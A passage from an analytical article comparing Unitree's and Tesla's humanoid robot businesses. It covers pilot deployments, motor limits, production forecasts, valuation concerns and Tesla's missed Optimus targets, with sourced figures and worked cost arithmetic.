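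The cost example partly supports Wang's order. Suppose the worker makes six hotel deliveries an hour instead of moving 120 boxes, and each failure takes ten minutes to fix. A robot working at a third of that pace attempts two deliveries an hour and breaks even with a success rate of only 44%, because it has so few chances to fail. Guests would complain even at much higher success rates. But a service job with a few slow tasks can tolerate a failure rate that would be too high for a production line, where one dropped part may also stop the machines around it.

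Reception work is even more forgiving. A robot that greets visitors has no hourly output to measure, and an awkward pause may even entertain them. This probably explains why guided tours already make up so much of Unitree's "industry" business. But a robot that makes money by attracting attention will earn less once visitors are used to it. Unitree warns in its prospectus that short-lived demand, such as robot rental, may cool and lead to price cuts across the industry.

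Unitree admits in the same document that consumers do not yet need a general-purpose robot at home, apart from some specific uses. Its smaller R1 humanoid starts at under $5,000 in some configurations, according to Fast Company, but a low price alone can't create that need.

### What have the pilots shown?

Companies announce pilot projects far more often than they publish results. China Daily doesn't name the car factories where Unitree's robots work or give the robots' output. Unitree had done no large-scale factory training by the end of 2025, according to its prospectus, so these projects are probably small or recent.

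At Tokyo's Haneda Airport, Japan Airlines and GMO AI & Robotics are testing G1s with passengers' bags and cargo. Fast Company reports that the trial will run through 2028, but gives no results. The job is hard for a G1, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say can carry 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes with its arms bent, or hold it at arm's length for about a minute. A packed suitcase often weighs 20 kilograms, so unless the G1s get help, they will have to push or guide the bags instead of lifting them.

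This limit comes from the motors, and a better AI model can only partly work around it. Unitree uses large motors with simple, low-ratio gearboxes, which are cheap and cope well with knocks but leave the motor to supply most of the force. The heat in a motor's windings is

P = I² × R

where I is the current and R the resistance. The turning force is roughly proportional to the current, so a load that needs twice the force produces four times the heat. Holding a box further from the body has the same effect as making it heavier. Better windings and cooling have helped a great deal, since the first G1s could carry 2 or 3 kilograms for only two or three minutes and then needed up to an hour's rest before working again. A longer-lasting solution may need stronger motors, which would add weight and cost.

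The G1s that do productive work mostly carry light or empty boxes. Knuhtsen and colleagues found one company with 30 of them and several with five or six. Customers presumably thought the robots were worth trying, but 30 robots at one company is closer to a long test than a standard purchase.

Competitors have made more progress in factories and warehouses. Agility's Digit moves 66 boxes an hour, or about one every 55 seconds, in a job where human workers spend much of their time waiting for other machines. Agility's customers include Toyota and the online retailer Mercado Libre. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots helped to assemble 30,000 cars in 2025, according to Campbell. The number of cars is a poor measure of how much labour the robots saved, because a robot that put only one part on each car would reach the same total. In December 2025, the battery maker CATL began what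 it called the first large-scale humanoid deployment in a commercial factory.

These examples show that some customers will let humanoids work on a real production line for months, but not whether the robots cost less than the people or simpler machines they replaced. Working that out requires figures for output, failures and supervision from the same site.

### Unitree's video and Unitree's factory

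In February 2026 Unitree posted a video of a humanoid assembling robots. It described the scene as "an actual deployment at Unitree's own robot factory", with the humanoid running a model called UnifoLM-X1-0. But as Chen points out, Unitree calls the same project a pilot in its prospectus and says that assembly is "currently mainly manual". It also says there that it has tested its general robot models in its factory, but that they are not yet in large-scale use in its products.

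Chen's visit supports the more modest description. In the building that makes the joint motors, he saw one or two new automated lines, while people worked at older winding machines on the rest of the floor. Unitree didn't allow photographs, and humanoids may have been working somewhere the tour didn't cover. But his account matches the prospectus, which Unitree has strong legal reasons to get right.

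The video may be literally true, since a robot that fits real parts on a real line is deployed there even if people do nearly all the assembly. But the phrase is misleading because most viewers would take it to mean that humanoids routinely help build Unitree's products.

Unitree has little to gain from replacing its factory workers with its own robots, so the fact that it hardly uses them doesn't prove they are useless. Chen found that labour made up only about 8% of production costs in 2025, or about $250 per robot across almost 32,000 robots, mostly dogs. Even free and perfect humanoids could save no more than that. A warehouse where wages are the main expense would be a much better test of whether the robots are useful.

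Unitree prefers ordinary machinery for the work it plans to automate, which is sensible because a machine that only winds motors doesn't need legs. It expects a new motor line to cut the labour in each motor by 57% and the total cost of one robot model by 1.7%. The factory it wants to build with the money from its listing will also have automated assembly lines.

Chen's hosts also told him that Wang had asked a G1 running GPT-6 to fetch a bottle of water from another room. The robot succeeded, but slowly. The task was similar to Wang's test for the ChatGPT moment a year earlier, but a robot that takes this long to fetch one bottle is still far from a product that saves people time.

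### A million robots in the first year?

Wang expects sales to rise sharply once the AI works. He told 央视财经 in October that demand could reach about a million robots in the first year after a breakthrough. He thinks wide use will eventually require ten million robots a year, which would also need larger server clusters and many more chips.

Wang's figure of one million is 65% higher than a forecast Unitree cites in its prospectus, and it could be reached two or three years earlier. That forecast, from the research firm GGII, is for worldwide humanoid sales of 605,700 in 2030. The two can be reconciled, because Wang's depends on a breakthrough in 2027 and GGII's may not assume one. But an investor should not treat both as support for the same expected growth.

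Supply would also have to grow quickly. TechNode reported that Unitree expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026. Chinese companies together shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of that year. If their shipments reached 80,000 for the whole year and then doubled every year, annual shipments would pass a million in 2030. A breakthrough in 2027 could create a million orders that year, but factories would probably fill most of them later.

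A humanoid with 29 joints, like a common version of the G1, needs 29 motors, not counting its hands, so a million robots need 29 million motors and ten million need 290 million. An automated line that finished a motor every 20 seconds, day and night, would make about 1.6 million a year. Building a million robots a year would therefore take about 18 such lines, and ten million would take about 184. China's car and electronics industries already work at this scale, but reaching it would be a very large step for a factory where people do much of the motor winding. Wang's complaint about faulty components suggests that yields would have to improve first.

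The number of server chips needed depends on how much of the computing is done on the robots themselves. Suppose ten million robots are in use and half are active at any moment. If one server chip can handle 20 active robots, they would need 250,000 chips, about as many as a very large AI data centre has. If each active robot needs its own chip, they would need 5 million. Robots that run small models on board would need far fewer server chips, but each would have to carry a more powerful computer. Unitree says in its prospectus that memory chips have become much more expensive, and about a fifth of its materials are imported, so a trade dispute could disrupt its production even if the motors were ready.

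Capacity for ten million robots a year also looks high beside longer-term outside forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects up to 13 million humanoids to be in use by 2035, according to a forecast Campbell quotes. Factories with that capacity would build 13 million in about 16 months. Wang was describing what wide adoption would require and gave no date for it, so the forecast doesn't contradict him, but it is a reason to doubt that the industry will need such factories soon.

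The weakest part of the claim is that the breakthrough would lead to the orders. In the warehouse example, where someone is standing by to help within minutes, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time loses money at half the worker's pace and barely breaks even at full pace. Robots could pass Wang's 80/80 criterion and still be too unreliable for many employers. Early buyers, researchers and wealthy households might want a million of them anyway, but not to save on wages.

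### Warnings of a bubble

The Chinese government supports the humanoid industry but has been cautious about it. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble. China had more than 150 humanoid makers, and Li said the country had to stop very similar products from flooding the market and squeezing out research. By June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues counted about 200 makers. With so many companies and so few working robots, many of the companies are bound to fail or merge.

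Unitree itself warned on 26 October that slow commercialisation could hurt its earnings and lead to a "valuation correction", after its shares had risen far more than the market for three trading days. The shares then cost 465 times annual earnings per share, Yicai Global reports, compared with an average of 38.5 for makers of general equipment. If the share price stayed the same, Unitree's profit would have to grow twelvefold to bring that ratio down to the average. Such notices are partly a legal routine, but the figures in this one are cause for serious concern.

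Unitree's finances are the best argument against talk of a bubble. The company makes a profit, has little debt and usually asks customers to pay some or all of the price in advance. If investors lost interest in humanoids, it would probably survive, unlike a start-up that depends on its next round of funding. Its shares could still be far too expensive, however. At 281 billion yuan, Unitree was worth about 120 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

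Knuhtsen and colleagues offer a more ambitious defence, comparing Unitree with the drone maker DJI, Wang's former employer. DJI's first Phantom drone, in 2013, had no built-in camera and flew for ten minutes, but it cost half as much as building a similar drone from parts. Sales to hobbyists paid for better versions, and by 2016 surveyors and inspectors were using DJI's drones for work. The G1 has followed the first part of this path, with a steep fall in price and with researchers as the buyers instead of hobbyists.

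The comparison with the Phantom fits the hardware well but the software less well. A hobbyist could fly a Phantom by hand, and each improvement to the camera or battery made it more useful to that pilot. As the example above shows, a humanoid with a full-time pilot is an expensive way to move a box. Better motors and lower prices will make humanoids profitable for more jobs, particularly in countries with high wages, but most of Unitree's valuation depends on its robots working without a pilot.

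## How do Unitree and Tesla's Optimus compare?

Tesla is also betting on robots that work without a pilot. It announced its humanoid, Optimus, in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects the robot to eventually bring in about 80% of the company's revenue. According to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus today.

The press paired the two companies in October mostly because their news came out together. Unitree launched the H2-X on 21 October. Musk talked about Optimus on Tesla's earnings call that evening, when it was already 22 October in China, and Wang spoke in Hangzhou on the 22nd. By early that afternoon, 财联社 had published an article quoting both men.

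Two days later TechRadar covered them, along with Figure, in a feature on the week's robot news. Its headline combined Unitree's plan for self-improving robots with a claim that Optimus production was ramping up "to hit 20,000 robots a week". Tesla's production is far below that rate, which would match Unitree's entire 2025 output of humanoids in two days.

### Where the figure of 20,000 a week comes from

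Musk's figure for Optimus production is a future rate. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year, or 20,000 a week for 50 weeks. Musk said reaching this rate would take at least a year, possibly longer, because parts of the design are still changing.

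Kaiyuan Securities, a brokerage quoted by the Chinese news outlet 财联社, gave a smaller figure based on parts supply. It expected Tesla's suppliers to have enough core parts for 2,000 to 2,500 robots a week by the end of October 2026. It also forecast about 100,000 robots in 2027 and called that forecast conservative. That total is just over 1,900 a week, so supply would not have to grow after October to meet the forecast.

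But having parts for 2,000 robots doesn't guarantee that all of them get built. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that an Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that output depends on the weakest link in the supply chain. If each part were in stock on 99.99% of days, independently of the others, all 10,000 would be in stock on only 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of days. Spare stock greatly reduces this problem, but one unreliable gear supplier can still hold up the whole line.

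Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) relays the best available figures for robots built, which come from the technology news site The Information. Tesla built a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla has published no count. 易 notes that the company's third-quarter report describes the line as in "Early Ramp" and leaves the space for Optimus capacity blank. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that the document contains no production target either.

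| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 a week | Full rate of the Fremont line, at least a year away | Musk, 21 October 2026 |
| About 100,000 in 2027 | Forecast of output | Kaiyuan Securities, October 2026 |
| 2,000 to 2,500 a week | Expected supply of core parts by the end of October | Kaiyuan Securities, October 2026 |
| Over 1,000 a week | Managers' goal for the end of 2026 | The Information, September 2026 |
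| Several hundred a week | Robots built in August | The Information, September 2026 |
| None | Sales to outside customers so far | Musk's timetable puts the first around the end of 2027 |

If "several hundred" a week means 300 to 700 and Tesla has kept up that pace, it built roughly 5,400 to 12,600 robots between the start of August and early December. By this rough estimate, Tesla may have built as many humanoids in four months as Unitree delivered in all of 2025, though it has not sold any. This suggests that Tesla is much further behind Unitree in sales than in production.

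Most of these robots are for testing, training and collecting data. According to Lambert's September article, even the V3 robots now coming off the line are not the version Tesla plans to sell, which will have to meet stricter durability standards.

### Musk's timetable

On the October call, Musk said Tesla still had to solve problems with the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including ensuring that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. He expected Tesla to solve them around the end of 2027, and said it could then deliver Optimus to other companies. The first jobs would be industrial ones that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock.

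Musk agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main hardware problem. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they can't heal like skin. It also needs custom gears, which Tesla doesn't yet consider reliable. Schurman (2026), in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, adds that workers still do much of the hand and forearm assembly manually, and that some automated stations are not accurate enough.

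Durability affects the hourly cost more than the price does. Suppose an Optimus costs $30,000 and works 4,000 hours a year, with annual servicing at 15% of the price, as in the warehouse example. If it lasts two years, it costs about $4.88 an hour. If it wears out after a month, or about 333 hours, it costs $90 an hour before servicing, three times as much as the worker it replaces. A $100,000 robot that lasts two years costs $16.25 an hour. If only the hands wear out and need replacing every month, at $5,000 a pair, they add $15 an hour.

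Musk repeated the timetable at Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. He expected useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and the first outside deliveries around the end of that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). But *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that Musk gave no number of robots. "At scale" could therefore mean 1,000 a week or 20,000.

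His plans for homes are less clear. Earlier in 2026 he expected the public to be able to buy an Optimus by late 2027, Schurman reports. In December he said robots could reach homes in roughly a year, but that industrial customers would come first and homes would follow as output grew.

### Tesla's earlier targets

Tesla has missed most of its earlier targets for Optimus. In January 2025, Musk forecast 10,000 robots that year, according to 尝鲜派 (2026) in *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*. techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* puts his forecast at 5,000, so he may have lowered it during the year. Tesla delivered about 150, according to Fast Company. In January 2026, Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing really useful work in Tesla's factories.

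The third version, Optimus V3, is also late. In October 2025 Musk promised to show it in February or March 2026 and said it would be "so real that you'll need to poke it", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla later moved the date to July or August, then said it might release a video first. Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) reported that images of a gold-and-black robot leaked in September, before any official unveiling. By the December meeting V3 was eight months late and Musk still gave no date, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

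Tesla did keep the promise it made in January 2026, and repeated in its second-quarter report, to start its first Optimus production line before the end of the year. The line had started by October. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, quotes the company as saying that the line had produced its first production-quality robots and that its process was suitable for a commercial product. The hundreds of robots made each week in August were therefore probably test builds.

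On the second-quarter call, which AllMind transcribed, Musk had also warned investors that the early part of the production ramp would be "quite flat and long" because so many of the parts are new. The slow start is therefore easier to excuse than his missed forecasts, for which the reports include no such warning.

Musk's date for solving the AI falls within Wang's range of 2027 to 2031. This only weakly supports Wang's forecast, because both men sell humanoids and have missed dates before. Musk also has a harder hardware problem to solve by then. Wang thought in 2025 that robot hardware was already more than adequate, while Tesla is still redesigning its hand.

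### Unitree's H2-X

The H2-X is closer to Optimus than the G1 is because it is adult-sized, at 170 centimetres and 65 kilograms. In Unitree's launch film, it does flying kicks, jumps down from a 4-metre platform, rolls and stands up again. It also lifts the front of a car and acts out security and rescue work, 央视财经 reports.

The jump is a good test of the robot's strength. After falling 4 metres, the robot lands at √(2 × 9.8 × 4) ≈ 8.9 metres per second. It has to absorb about 65 × 9.8 × 4 ≈ 2,550 joules, roughly 20 times its kinetic energy at a brisk walk. A robot that does this without breaking a joint is very tough, although the film doesn't show how many H2-Xs broke before one landed well.

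The car lift is harder to believe without more detail. Lifting the front wheels off the ground by the bumper takes a force of about W × a / b, where W is the car's weight, a is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of gravity and b is the distance from the rear axle to the bumper. For a 1,200-kilogram car with a = 1.5 metres and b = 3.4 metres, that is about 5,200 newtons, or eight times the robot's own weight. The car may have been lighter, or the robot may have raised only the body on its springs, without lifting the wheels.

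*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a robotics newsletter, reports that Unitree has given no price, delivery date or full specification for the H2-X, and that the film never shows whether somebody was steering the robot. The standard H2 costs $29,900 and runs for about three hours. Unitree advertises eight hours for the H2-X, but that is for standing still, so the two run times can't be compared.

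On the second-quarter call, Musk dismissed many impressive robot videos as "pre-programmed", which could well be true of the kicks in this video. But 胡 notes that Tesla has rarely shown Optimus handling objects since the first prototype. Unitree has shown footage of 64 household tasks, though without success rates.

### The two companies side by side

The table uses the G1 and H2-X for Unitree. Fast Company's delivery figures for 2025 are not quite comparable, because Unitree's 5,500 counts only robots that reached customers. Tesla had no outside customers, so its 150 must be mostly or entirely robots for its own use.

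| | Unitree | Tesla Optimus | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in 2025 | Over 5,500 humanoids | About 150 | Fast Company, May 2026 |
| Delivered in 2026 | No full-year total yet; 10,000 to 20,000 expected | None outside Tesla | TechNode, 2026; 凤凰网科技, December 2026 |
| Price | G1 $27,300; H2-X not announced | Not announced; Musk estimated $20,000 to $30,000 in 2024 | Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2026; *Media Monitor*, October 2026; Schurman, October 2026 |
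| Height and weight | G1 about 130 cm, 40 kg; H2-X 170 cm, 65 kg | V3 not yet unveiled | Unitree, 2025; Paganini, 2026; 央视财经, October 2026; 中财网, December 2026 |
| Main users | Research and education | Tesla itself | Chen, 2026; Lambert, September 2026 |
| AI approach | Own models, partly open; self-improvement loop in preliminary research | Basic training on human data, then reinforcement learning | 智东西, September 2026; 胡, October 2026 |
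| Data | About 2,500 hours from real robots for WLA-1.0 | Human data; 10,000 to 20,000 practice robots planned | 智东西, September 2026; Lambert, October 2026 |
| Manufacturing | Mostly manual assembly; new factory planned | Line for a million a year, mostly installed; much manual work on hands | Chen, 2026; Lambert and Schurman, October 2026 |

Schurman reports that some analysts expect Optimus to eventually sell for $50,000 to $100,000, well above Musk's estimate. At the December meeting, Tesla said the cost of making an Optimus was approaching the expected cost of its Cybercab, a driverless taxi that sells from $29,990. If Tesla makes a profit on the taxi at that price, the robot would end up costing less than $30,000 to build. A G1 costs about $9,000 to build, but it is much smaller and has simpler hands.

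### Unitree's advantages

Unitree's best advantage is that thousands of people outside the company already use its robots. Anyone in North America, Europe or Japan can order a G1 on the shopping site AliExpress, according to Fast Company. Laboratories then do research that Unitree would otherwise have to pay for. An outside group used a G1 for VioLA, which succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts with objects. Nobody outside Tesla can run such an experiment on an Optimus.

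Open models and datasets add to this, since a laboratory with a G1 can start from Unitree's work. But competitors can read the same papers and download the same data, as Zhang and colleagues did for the TianGong humanoid. Unitree also doesn't automatically receive recordings from the robots it sells, so G1s in laboratories would help its self-improvement loop only if their owners agreed to share their tests.

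Unitree can also make robots cheaply and in quantity, and it earns money from each one. 尝鲜派 reports that Musk couldn't think of a company outside China that could scale up humanoid production. Tesla depends partly on Chinese industry too. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes Tesla auditing Chinese suppliers in September, though Musk says his company makes much of the robot in-house.

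### Tesla's advantages

Tesla can be its own first customer, which avoids several of the problems Unitree faces. It can rearrange a workstation to suit the robot, keep every recording and tolerate failures that would drive away an outside customer. Unitree has a factory too, but its labour costs are so low that robots could save it very little. The robots in Tesla's factories are still confined to supervised areas and programmed for particular tasks, according to Lambert's September article, so Tesla has not yet turned this advantage into much useful work.

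Tesla's clearest lead is in capital. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla held $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter. At that rate, it spends as much in a month as Unitree raised from its listing. That spending also covers cars and chips, and Tesla doesn't give a separate figure for Optimus. Tesla's quarterly profit fell by 43%, but it can afford several more years of delay.

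Tesla is already building for much higher output. A second Optimus factory, in Texas, had most of its steel frame by September, Zhou writes. It will make the fourth version of the robot, with a planned capacity of 10 million a year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Wang thinks the entire industry will need that many for wide use. If the hand or the AI isn't ready until 2030, Tesla will have spent heavily on an idle factory.

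Tesla's driving data is of limited use for training Optimus. The company has 1.74 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software, and its cars record a huge amount of video, but the video shows roads, so a robot can't learn from it how hard to grip a cup. Musk acknowledged on the October call that Tesla has no comparable fleet of robots to collect data. Tesla's chips and its experience training large models on video probably do carry over. The company plans to put its AI5 chip, which has about ten times the computing power of the current one, into Optimus around April 2027.

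Tesla is also combining its vision technology with Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (2 December 2026) described the first result, "Groktimus", which controls a computer in real time and plays games. This could help a robot plan and react quickly, but playing games doesn't test whether it can feel a cup slipping from its grip.

Tesla plans to collect robot data in an "Optimus Academy" where 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks. In one hour, 10,000 robots would record four times as many hours as Unitree used for WLA-1.0. Every attempt would need scoring, and the robots would need help when they got stuck. If each got stuck every 12 minutes, as the arm in Fang and colleagues' experiment did, there would be 50,000 rescues an hour. At a minute per rescue, that would require more than 800 people.

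In Tesla's academy, as in Unitree's loop, robots practise, receive scores and improve. According to 胡, Tesla starts with human data and then has the robot practise extensively in simulation and the real world. Tesla's reported plan doesn't include coding agents that rewrite the training program, the main idea in Wang's plan. Tesla is spending money on more practice, while Unitree hopes to get more from each round. The two approaches would work well together, and either company could copy the other's.

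### Other rivals

Unitree and Tesla have other strong competitors. AgiBot may have shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of 2026. Musk claims that nobody is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics look at least as far along. *China's EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots* (Ren, 2026) reports that BYD, another Chinese carmaker, intends to sell robots through its dealers worldwide but has given no date for mass production. These carmakers share Tesla's advantage of being able to test their robots in their own factories.

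### Work done per robot

Neither Unitree nor Tesla reports how much useful work its robots do, so delivery figures can't show which company is ahead. Suppose one company has 10,000 robots that each save two hours of human work a week, and another has 1,000 that each save 40. The smaller fleet saves twice as much work. But if each of its robots also needs 30 hours of supervision a week, the fleet's net saving is only 10,000 hours, half as much as the larger fleet's.

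Limited evidence suggests that both companies' humanoids were doing almost no useful work at the start of 2026. At most 250 of Unitree's went into productive work in 2025, mostly under remote control, and Musk said none of Tesla's did anything really useful in a factory. Both companies have built thousands more since then. Tesla's robots could now be doing more work than Unitree's, or they could still be doing almost none.

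There is no shared test of their AI either. In October, Musk promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. He said he would release it within a month or two, so it is due by about 21 December. Unless Tesla says how many attempts the robot needed, the video will be no easier to judge than Unitree's.
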